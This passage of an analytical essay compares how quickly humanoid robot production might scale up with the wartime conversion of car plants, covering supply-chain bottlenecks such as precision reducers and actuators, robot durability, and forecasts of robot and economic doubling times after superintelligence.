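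American car makers did some of each. They switched to army trucks quickly because they already had the tools and suppliers. For aircraft, the country mostly had to build new plants and wait for new machines. The aircraft growth rates in the table therefore describe an industry that converted relatively little, and they would be a poor guide to robot production if car plants could make robots with few changes.

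Reducers are probably the best place to look for an answer. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to rise at least fourfold by 2030 under existing plans, and think it could rise 10- to 30-fold if demand soared. Reducers can be made without clean rooms, and their tolerances are in micrometres rather than the nanometres of chip-making. If car suppliers could switch their gear-cutting machines and workers to reducers within a year or two, supply could rise much faster than these forecasts, and the capacity method would be the better guide. If they had to order new machines first, robot output would be closer to the wartime growth curve.

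Tesla's Fremont plant will provide some early evidence. The company wants to make a million robots a year in space where it recently built fewer than 50,000 cars a year. That would be more than 20 robots for every car, over twice Todd's ratio, although the old line was running well below capacity. But if each Optimus needed as many planetary reducers as Denain and Rivière's model robot, a million robots would require twice the world's current output of reducers. Tesla could therefore finish converting the factory and still lack the parts to run it at the planned rate.

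## How does building robots differ from building bombers and tanks?

Robots are harder to mass-produce than wartime weapons were, mainly because nobody has finished designing a general-purpose one and because a robot has to keep working for years. In other ways they should be easier, because they are small, they share many kinds of parts with electric cars, and today's car industry is far larger than Detroit's was in 1941. But most of these advantages will matter only once someone has designed a robot good enough to mass-produce.

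### Unfinished designs

Wartime plants mostly received designs that already worked. Consolidated had designed the B-24 before Ford agreed to build it. The army kept asking for changes, but even the early versions could carry bombs. Chrysler's engineers had to develop a new tank while their plant was under construction, but armies already knew what a tank had to do and roughly how to build one.

Humanoid makers have not settled on a dominant design for joints, sensors, frames or batteries, according to *The Humanoid Hardware Value Chain* (Bezold, Moehlenkamp et al., 2026), a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer IPA and the consultancy P3. The study treats this variety as a major obstacle to mass production. A supplier that buys special tools to make one company's joints may find that no other company can use those joints.

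Robot models also go out of date quickly. Figure began retiring its second-generation robot after the eleven-month trial at BMW. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company completely redesigned the wrist electronics for the next model, removing a circuit board and the moving cables. A factory with expensive tooling for the old wrist would have had to scrap some of it.

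Tesla's design is more settled. Its executives said in October that they had nearly finalized most of the robot's mechanical and electrical design, apart from the hand, 虎嗅网 reported. But the company has badly missed its production forecasts. In January 2025 Musk projected 50,000 to 100,000 robots for 2026, according to The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled*. The production rate reported for August was far too low to reach even 50,000.

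The best evidence that design maturity matters comes from the ventilator programmes of 2020, in which none of Britain's entirely new designs led to an order. But robot makers have years to develop a design, rather than the few weeks those teams had.

### Software instead of a crew

A bomber was useless without a crew, so the value of wartime output also depended on skills that factories couldn't produce. The German air force, for example, ran short of pilots in 1944.

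The armed forces knew how to train pilots for their bombers, but nobody yet knows how to make software that lets robots do most manual jobs. Musk told investors in July that companies had pre-programmed or remotely controlled the robots in the impressive videos online, according to AllMind's transcript.

Once such software exists, it should be much easier to supply than crews, because a company can copy a working program to a million robots, whereas every additional bomber needed more trained people. Each robot still needs a computer to run the program, and Musk expects a shortage of AI chips to limit Optimus production unless Tesla builds its own chip plant. The need for software is therefore a reason to expect robot production to start late, but not necessarily to grow slowly afterwards.

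Kokotajlo thinks software has always been the main obstacle. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a copy of the online discussion of Todd's essay, he wrote that a hand as dexterous as a person's was difficult but possible to build, and that a very expensive prototype probably already existed. Another participant pointed to a robot that students had built from about $30,000 of parts. It emptied a dishwasher, folded laundry and made a bed while a person controlled it remotely.

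This is good evidence that a fairly cheap body can do many household tasks when a person controls it, but a video can't show whether it would last through a year of factory shifts. Bezold and colleagues expect hardware to largely determine whether humanoids are reliable and economical, even if AI continues to improve.

### Guaranteed orders or profit

The wartime government promised to buy the weapons, stopped civilian car production and rationed the metals that factories competed for, but robot makers have no such customer. According to *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, an article by the consultancy McKinsey, suppliers won't build dedicated production lines while orders are small, so parts remain expensive, and expensive robots attract few orders. Robot makers could break this cycle by guaranteeing to buy large volumes for several years, but they don't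 know when their products will be ready.

American aircraft companies also hesitated in 1940, and the government paid for most of the new plants. The lack of a guaranteed buyer is therefore a serious disadvantage for robots now.

High profits could make up for the lack of government orders if robots became good enough to replace workers. Investors are already taking on some of the risk. Venture capital funding for robotics more than tripled between 2023 and 2025, to $40.7 billion a year, according to McKinsey. One large car and industrial supplier had no humanoid business and became a leading supplier of actuators in under two years. Companies will therefore invest without a government order, but these examples don't show that profit alone could redirect a whole industry.

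A car maker may also be reluctant to give up cars that sell well, as Detroit's car makers were in 1940. Tesla said in October that its backlog of car orders was the largest in four years and that battery supply was limiting how fast it could expand car production (ETV Bharat reproduces the company's post). Robots would compete for some of the same batteries, although each needs only a small one. A 60-kilowatt-hour car battery has as much capacity as the batteries of 25 robots, using Todd's eight-hour battery.

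The lack of a ban on car production matters less in the early years. At Todd's ratio of about nine robots per car, converting 1 per cent of the world's car capacity would make room for roughly 8 million robots a year, which is within the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible by the end of 2030. Car makers could free that much space by closing their least profitable lines, as Tesla did.

### Buildings, machines and workers

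Robots fit into existing buildings much more easily than bombers do. The average American airframe of 1944 weighed as much as 57 robots of 80 kilograms each. The Air Corps' worries about floor space and clearances don't apply to a machine the size of a person, and Tesla could reuse its building at Fremont.

A car plant's equipment may be harder to reuse now than it was in 1941. Kokotajlo mentioned that a robot factory wouldn't need a gigapress, a huge machine that casts large sections of a car's body. He meant this as a sign that robots are simpler to make, but it also means that an expensive machine, along with much of a modern body shop, would be useless for making them.

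Wartime car makers eventually used about 66 per cent of their machine tools for war work, including truck production. Without a similar figure for modern plants, it's hard to say whether modern plants are more specialised. Some of their equipment is more flexible, since a technician can reprogram a robotic arm to do a new job, while a stamping die makes only one shape.

Computers have also sped up design, which may help explain how engineers could check Ford's ventilator in days. But faster design doesn't shorten the wait for someone to build the production machinery, which engine plants also faced during the war. Bezold and colleagues report that a limited supply of high-precision grinding machines is holding back production of the screws that some robot joints use.

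Workers were easier to find at the beginning of the wartime expansion, when millions of Americans were unemployed or outside the labour force. Robot makers can't count on so many new workers, but they may find experienced ones in some places. European car suppliers are losing business and cutting jobs, according to Bezold and colleagues, and their engineers already know how to make precise moving parts in large numbers. Overall, labour is probably a modest disadvantage for robots.

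The size of the car industry is a clearer advantage. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, almost 19 times the number of cars and trucks sold by American plants in 1941. This greatly increases how many robots converted plants might eventually make, but it doesn't make any one plant quicker to convert. The plants also belong to many companies in many countries, so no single government could direct them all.

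### How much do cars and robots have in common?

One commenter on Todd's essay suggested that a car factory is much further from an advanced robot factory than a wartime car factory was from an aircraft factory. The commenter thought robots were a big step up in complexity and asked whether it might take a decade or more just to reach 10,000 sufficiently capable robots a year.

Kokotajlo was unsure about the wartime comparison but didn't think the gap between making cars and making robots today was large. He pointed out that Tesla was already making both, and repeated his view that they need the same basic components and similar tolerances. He was describing only his minimal robot, which might work slowly because its fingers were too thick for some tasks.

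McKinsey's breakdown of a humanoid's parts allows a rough test of these views. The table shows each group of parts, its share of the total parts cost, and how much its suppliers overlap with those of electric cars and other large industries.

| Parts | Share of cost (per cent) | Already made at scale | Hard to scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuators | 40 to 60 | motors, power electronics, standard bearings | precision gearboxes, roller screws, magnets |
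| Sensors | 10 to 20 | cameras, laser scanners | force and touch sensors |
| Computing and control | 10 to 15 | chips and circuit boards | a standard, safety-certified control system |
| Structure | 5 to 10 | metal and plastic parts | little, once designs settle |
| Batteries | 5 to 10 | battery cells | little |

Kokotajlo is right about batteries and motors, and largely right about chips. His claim about tolerances is weaker. Many robot joints use a strain-wave gearbox, in which a thin metal ring flexes as it turns, allowing a small motor to move a heavy limb precisely. McKinsey says only a few companies make these gearboxes, and a new production line needs special tools, very accurate measuring equipment and lengthy testing. Cycloidal gearboxes are easier to mass-produce, so a robot maker might redesign its joints to use them.

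Planetary roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a strong push or pull, could be even scarcer. Few companies make them, delivery is slow, and there are few good substitutes. The car industry also can't help much with force sensors, because a technician has to calibrate each one carefully.

Even parts that robots share with other products may need changing. Bezold and colleagues credit car and automation suppliers with making it possible to build humanoid prototypes quickly. But many of these suppliers' parts fall short in continuous use because engineers designed them for other conditions. A humanoid's joints repeatedly change direction under load and have to be very light. Cheap motors and gearboxes can move a demonstration robot, but parts good enough for industry can cost up to ten times as much.

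McKinsey and P3 both advise companies on entering this market, so they have some reason to emphasise shortages that new suppliers could fill. But Musk's account also suggests such shortages. He said that when Tesla began making electric cars, it could at least buy wheels, mirrors, windscreens and body panels from existing suppliers, which it could not do for Optimus.

An electric car probably shares more kinds of parts with a humanoid than a 1941 car did with a bomber. Detroit's engines were the wrong size for aircraft, and its dies stamped the wrong shapes. But the commenter has a good case about joints and hands, which account for a large share of a robot's cost. Tesla's latest Optimus has 28 actuators in its body and 50 in its hands, according to McKinsey, so even a car supplier that could make all the body actuators would supply little more than a third of the total.

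The parts also come from many countries. China mines about 69 per cent of the world's rare earths and processes about 90 per cent of the world's magnets, and its new export licensing rules have already disrupted supplies. Leading makers of precision gearboxes are in Japan and Germany. American officials could ration aluminium during the war, but no government outside China could ration magnets in the same way.

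This is a bigger problem for American and European companies than for Chinese ones. China makes many of the components for its own electric cars, and The Next Web reports that its robot makers can buy actuators and precision motors from smartphone suppliers. A Chinese conversion might therefore be more like the American wartime effort, with most suppliers under one government.

### Wear and repair

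Many wartime products, including bombers and Liberty ships, didn't need to last long. A robot is worth buying only if it does enough work before it wears out, and early failures reduce the number in service.

Bezold and colleagues tested two-legged humanoids in-house and found serious wear, overheating and wasted energy. As the joints wore down, the robots became less precise. The most advanced robot hands cost more than $70,000, and cheaper ones usually didn't last long enough for industrial work.

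The trial at BMW is more encouraging. Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts on weekdays and moved more than 90,000 pieces of sheet metal in about 1,250 operating hours, according to BMW Group. Figure reported few hardware failures, and the forearm failed most often. The company aimed for the robot to place over 99 per cent of parts correctly and to need no human help during a shift, but it doesn't say in its account whether the robot met either target.

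Todd assumes a robot can work continuously for three years, or about 26,300 hours, which is 21 times the 1,250 hours of the BMW trial. Figure also refers to "robots" at the plant, so those 1,250 hours may not all have been on one machine. There is still very little evidence that a humanoid can last as long as Todd assumes.

One reader of Todd's essay objected that he had left out repairs, and described flights full of technicians going to service automated equipment in Monterrey, a Mexican manufacturing city. Todd replied that robot repair shops would become as common as garages, and guessed that a car's yearly maintenance cost less than 10 per cent of its price. A reader answered that a car running 20 hours a day would cover 22 times the usual distance, so its maintenance might cost about 220 per cent of its price each year. Todd accepted that his estimate of the total hardware cost could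 be too low by a factor of two.

Robots would still be economic even at the reader's figure. A $10,700 robot that lasted three years and needed repairs worth 220 per cent of its price would cost about $1.30 an hour, before electricity and computing. Finding enough people to do the repairs could be harder. If each robot broke down once a week and took a technician four hours to fix, a fleet of 3 million would need about 214,000 technicians at work every day. Todd's billion robots a year would lead to a fleet of 3 billion and need 214 million technicians. If each robot broke down only once a year, about 4 million technicians would be enough for that larger fleet.

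Batteries also limit how much work each robot can do. Current humanoids run for about two to four hours on a charge, according to Bezold and colleagues. A robot that worked for three hours and charged for one would work three-quarters of the time. Kokotajlo doubts this is a significant obstacle, since a factory robot could stay plugged in. The Chinese company Ubtech has a model that changes its own battery, although Bezold and colleagues consider battery swapping hard to justify on cost.

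### The differences compared

The table shows how each difference affects the speed of scaling up robots compared with wartime weapons. The last column rates the evidence for that effect.

| Difference from wartime production | Effect on robots | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose designs are unfinished | slower | strong |
| Robots need software instead of a crew | later start, then easier growth | strong for the delay, weak for the later growth |
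| No guaranteed buyer, ban on rival products or rationing | slower, especially for suppliers | moderate |
| Profit could replace state orders | faster, if robots can replace workers | weak |
| Fewer idle workers | somewhat slower | weak |
| Car plants may be more specialised | slower | weak |
| Robots are small and light | faster, because existing buildings are suitable | strong |
| The car industry is much larger | higher possible output, but no faster conversion of each plant | strong |
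| Computers help with design and tooling | faster | moderate for design, weak for tooling |
| Electric cars use similar parts | faster, except for precision joints, hands and touch sensors | moderate |
| Parts come from many countries | slower, especially outside China | moderate |
| Robots must last for years and need repairs | fewer in service for a given output | moderate, from short trials and tests |

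## Would AI and robot labour make conversion faster than it was in wartime?

AI could plausibly make converting a factory two or three times faster than it was in the war, mainly by shortening ramp-up. A larger gain would also require machines, buildings and permits to arrive much sooner. The best-known calculations, in which the number of robots or the size of the whole economy doubles about once a year, mostly describe an economy that is already fully automated, so they are much less useful for estimating how soon a car plant could start making robots.

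### A scenario and two guesses

*AI 2027* is a scenario, with figures chosen to illustrate one possible future. In it, superintelligence (AI much better than the best people at every mental task) arrives in December 2027. During 2028, America and China set up special economic zones where an AI system plans production and governments waive most regulations. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI build the factories, following the AI system's instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month.

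That would be 12 million a year. Denain and Rivière's scenario has humanoid output at 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, so reaching 12 million a year by the end of 2028 would mean doubling output every two months. Even American tank production never grew that fast. If the robots were all humanoids, they would need about 24 times the present supply of precision reducers. But *AI 2027* describes a variety of robots, and some types are already made in larger numbers. Denain and Rivière say the world makes about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners.

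Kokotajlo's own estimate, which he called a guess, is higher. In the online discussion of Todd's essay, he wrote that output could reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year of superintelligence. Even in this very fast forecast, physical work takes up nearly all of the first six months. He imagined that an AI system that had studied two decades of data from companies such as Tesla and Ford might plan the refit of existing factories in a week, but that carrying out the plan would take six months and bring output to a million robots a year.

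He cited the rocket company SpaceX, which he thought moved about five times faster than its rival Blue Origin, as evidence that better management can overcome bottlenecks. The comparison suggests that firms in the same industry can differ greatly in speed, but not that a superintelligent manager could work about five times faster than the best firm.

Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history. He expects AI to help manage factory construction and robots to work on building sites day and night. He also told Kokotajlo that a fivefold gain over a human-run effort sounded plausible.

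How long the build-up would take with a fivefold speed-up depends heavily on how fast output would grow without it. Kokotajlo guesses that a human-run effort would take five years, with output growing tenfold each year. A fivefold speed-up would cut that to one year, but output never grew that fast during the war. If robot output grew at the pace of American airframe production in 1941 and 1942, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take almost ten years, or two with the speed-up. If output instead doubled once a year, as in Todd's slower scenario, it would take 17 years, which his range of 2- to 10-fold speed-ups would cut to between 20 months and eight and a half years.

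### What AI could shorten

AI could probably help most with ramp-up, which took about two-thirds of the time at the two best-known wartime plants. Many of the delays came from changing designs, crowded shop floors and inexperienced workers. An AI system could test a production line in simulation before anyone installed it, reschedule work when a part was late, trace a fault to the machine that caused it, and guide new workers through their tasks.

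Forethought estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, before robots replace them. Better instructions might make the average worker twice as productive, since the best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better planning might triple output, which is roughly the gap between top firms and average ones. Office workers moving to manual jobs would double it again. Multiplied together, these gains give a factor of 12, which Forethought rounds to 10.

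Only the first two factors would make a given plant and workforce more productive, and together they give a factor of six. Even that may be too high, because top firms often have better equipment as well as better managers.

Willow Run took 14 months to go from contract to first bomber and another 27 to reach peak output. If AI had made ramp-up six times faster and changed nothing else, the total would have fallen from 41 months to about 18, making the whole conversion 2.2 times faster. The same calculation for Chrysler's tank plant gives 2.5 times. Removing ramp-up altogether would have made Willow Run 2.9 times faster and the tank plant 3.5 times faster. A tenfold gain would have required Willow Run to reach peak output about four months after Ford signed the contract.

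This calculation is only a rough guide. AI could also shorten the design work before the first unit is built, which would increase the gain. But some of the ramp-up delay came from missing machine tools, which better scheduling could not replace.

### Machines, buildings and permits

A factory can't start until its machines arrive. Binder's series of technical essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, puts delivery times at a few weeks for standard machinery and more than a year for some specialised equipment. AI could reduce the wait by designing robots that standard machines can make. But if robots needed precision gears, somebody would still have to build and test the machines that cut them.

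Building times vary more, so there is more room for improvement. Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, while similar projects outside China usually take two years or more. Binder thinks robot crews working around the clock could finish a factory in three to six months. That would be a large gain in America but a modest one in China. It would do little to speed up a conversion that reused the building.

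Urgency and money have not always been enough to start an industry quickly. Denain and Rivière note that America needed four years to build up synthetic rubber production from almost nothing, even with wartime government funding.

Permits are different because a government can waive them, as *AI 2027* assumes. But wartime factories had urgent government backing too, so quick approval would mostly give robot makers the conditions those factories had. Todd warns that a public backlash could instead lead governments to ban robots in many kinds of work.

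Robots themselves would add little labour at first. When a reader argued that robots building robot factories should dominate the growth, Todd replied that many people can already do factory work, so robots would matter more later, when companies could no longer hire enough workers. Denain and Rivière leave robots building robot factories out of their forecast because they expect this to begin only after factories have made the first few waves of capable robots.

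Night shifts may be an exception. The typical wartime aircraft plant used only about half of its capacity, so robots staffing every shift might have nearly doubled its output without new machines, if its suppliers had kept up.

### Forethought's two estimates

Forethought's research note, by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast the number of robots could double once AI can control them as well as people control their bodies. It assumes today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI labour. Both of its methods give a doubling time of about a year.

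The first compares the value that factories add each year with the value of their buildings and equipment. If a factory worth $1 billion adds $1 billion of value a year, and all of it goes into more factories, the stock of factories can double in a year. American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital:

doubling time ≈ $5.4 trillion ÷ $2.6 trillion ≈ 2.1 years

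(The note prints both figures as billions, and its summary table has the fraction upside down, but its worked example is correct.)

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the doubling time. Big factories often take more than a year to build, and workers' pay absorbs about half of the costs, but automated factories could run day and night. They think these effects roughly cancel out. Finally, they suppose that superhuman management would cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4, to between six months and a year.

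The data therefore support a figure of about two years, and the rest of the estimate is a judgement about AI. The simple division slightly overstates the doubling time, since new machines would start producing before the stock had fully doubled. With continuous reinvestment, the same figures give 1.4 years. But these figures cover only manufacturing's own capital. Factories also need power stations, mines and railways, which would have to grow too, and some output has to replace worn-out machines.

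The second method asks how soon a robot could earn enough to pay for another one. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot produces six times as much, because it works three shifts and is twice as productive as the average worker:

$100,000 per robot ÷ $240,000 earned per year ≈ 5 months

They consider this too fast. The price of a robot includes only a small share of the cost of the factory that makes it, and doubling the number of robots every few months would mean paying for new factories almost at once. Building those factories in weeks would be very expensive, if possible at all. These costs raise the estimated doubling time to one or two years. Not having to pay human engineers and managers might then halve it, to about a year or less.

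This method is more sensitive to its assumptions, and the paper gives it less weight. If the robot were only as productive as an average worker, the payback time in the first step would be 10 months instead of five. If it also cost $300,000, like Agility's Digit, the payback time would be two and a half years. Wages for manual work would probably fall as robots became common, which would lengthen the payback further.

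*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the earnings from existing robots needn't pay for new ones, because such high returns would attract outside investors. Growth would then depend on how fast factories could physically build robots. This is a fair reason to expect faster growth than the payback time implies, but it also makes the payback time a poor guide to the physical limits.

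The note is less definite than its headline figure. Its main text gives about a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades". The authors expect growth to speed up later as technology improves. They use animals such as fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, as a guide to the eventual limit on growth speed.

### Binder's calculation for the whole economy

The idea that labour is the limit on growth predates these estimates. *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog, argued that factories can already double physical capital within weeks or months, but the economy can't produce workers nearly as fast. Machines that replaced workers would remove this limit.

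In August 2026 Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, published a calculation that tested the idea with much more detailed data. He used American government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017, along with other tables of the buildings and equipment each industry uses. He assumes that AI and robots do all the work but that production methods stay the same.

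A simplified economy with one product shows the method. Suppose machines worth $80 make $100 of goods a year. Production uses up $40 of the goods, and another $8 replaces worn-out machines. The remaining $52 can become new machines, so the stock can grow at 65 per cent a year and double in about 13 months. Binder applies the same method to all industries together, looking for the mix of output that lets every industry grow at the same, fastest possible rate. His calculation includes the mines and power stations that Forethought's first method leaves out.

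The table shows his results as he adds more realistic assumptions. The doubling times come from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

| Assumption, added in turn | Years to double, plants keep today's hours | Years to double, plants staffed day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 1.4 | 1.0 |
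| Equipment takes a month to come into use, buildings six months | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume around half of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The result is fairly robust to slow construction. Even if buildings took two years to become useful, the economy could double in about a year and a half with plants running day and night. Binder's article says that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly change the growth rate, but in his technical results it lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's operating hours. His standard robot costs $30,000, and Digit now costs about ten times that.

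Production methods would also change, which could speed things up. In the third part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives a central estimate of four to eight months once factories adapt to robots, for example by using cheaper, less durable equipment.

### Why the first doubling takes longer

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries for such growth. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output but would make up 17 per cent in Binder's fastest-growing economy. In the second part of the series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the change with people's consumption held at its present level. Machinery and metal production double within months. Electricity is the slowest of the essential industries to double, because it is already large and needs a lot of equipment. It takes 4.3 years at today's working hours and 2.4 years if all plants run day and night. Realistic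 construction delays raise the second figure to about four years. The next doubling takes roughly two more years.

Binder also found that reusing existing buildings and equipment saved a few months at most, even when he assumed that almost everything was reusable. Most factories are already making things people need, and much of the remaining capital is housing, which is little use for making machines.

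This weakens the case for conversion as a way to speed up the whole economy, but it doesn't rule out an early boost to robot production. Car plants are a small part of the economy, and Binder's result is about electricity. His model has about 20 million robots in use by the fourth year, far fewer than Todd expects factories to make in one year. But the model builds only as many robots as a growing industrial economy needs, so it doesn't test how many robots car plants could make.

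There may be less reason to convert car plants if AI becomes a good manager, because a superintelligent planner could give any new factory much of the knowledge that car companies contributed in the war. Car plants might also be busy making cars. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, motor vehicles rise from 1.8 to 6.2 per cent of output.

### Objections and replies

In the debate between Cotra and Lee, Lee allowed 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype to a large fleet. Binder responds to forecasts of slow adoption by arguing that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled labourers than like a new machine. He also argues that a few years' delay hardly matters when nobody knows whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of the whole century, but in conversion a few years' delay could double or triple the time from decision to full output.

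Lee also doubts that robot hands are good enough. Binder thinks intelligence can make up for simple hands, since amputees have farmed and welded with a split hook that had no sense of touch. This is a good reply about dexterity, but it doesn't address wear. Gearboxes would still wear out, although a smarter controller might put less strain on them.

Some tasks may be hard to automate. Binder calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before industry needed more workers, because people could move from the other 19 tasks. This assumes that they can learn the remaining task and get to where the work is. Even in 1944, American industry was short of workers with certain skills and in certain places.

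One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would buy so much output, since people don't want a new car every other day. Another replied that someone could keep building automated factories on an alien planet without caring what its inhabitants wanted. On this view, the factories' owners could be the buyers. The war is a real example of demand that didn't come from consumers, since governments bought most of the additional output and consumers bought almost none.

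Regulation could also slow growth. Binder expects countries that restrict robots to fall behind those that allow them. In Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, he defended roughly annual doubling even under heavy regulation. Competition might well weaken a ban over time, but it wouldn't help a company whose first factory was waiting for a permit.

### A yearly doubling and the wartime rates

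Doubling every year is slower than weapons production grew at its fastest, but much faster than the whole wartime economy grew.

| What doubles | Source of the figure | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| American tank output, 1941 | record | 3.3 months |
| American airframe weight, 1941 and 1942 | record | about 7 months |
| German arms output, 1942 to 1944 | record | about 17 months |
| American GDP, 1939 to 1944 | record | about 6 years |
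| Yearly humanoid output after superintelligence, Kokotajlo | guess | about 3 weeks |
| Robot economy in *AI 2027* | scenario | a year or less |
| Robots in the world, Forethought | rough calculation | about 1 year |
| Output of a fully automated economy, Binder | calculation | about 1 year, or under 2 with construction delays |
| First doubling of electricity, Binder | calculation | about 4 years |

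Binder's automated economy could keep growing for much longer than wartime weapons production did, because it makes its own workers and materials, while the weapons plants drew theirs from the rest of the economy. Its doubling time of one year is best compared with that of American GDP, which would have taken six years to double at its wartime pace.

The weapons figures are the closer comparison for the first years of robot production, and by that standard a yearly doubling would be slow. Wartime aircraft output by weight grew 42-fold in four years, while four yearly doublings give 16-fold growth. If output doubled yearly from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025, it would take six years to reach a million a year. To beat the wartime record early on, robot makers would have to draw on the car industry and its suppliers before they had many robots to help.
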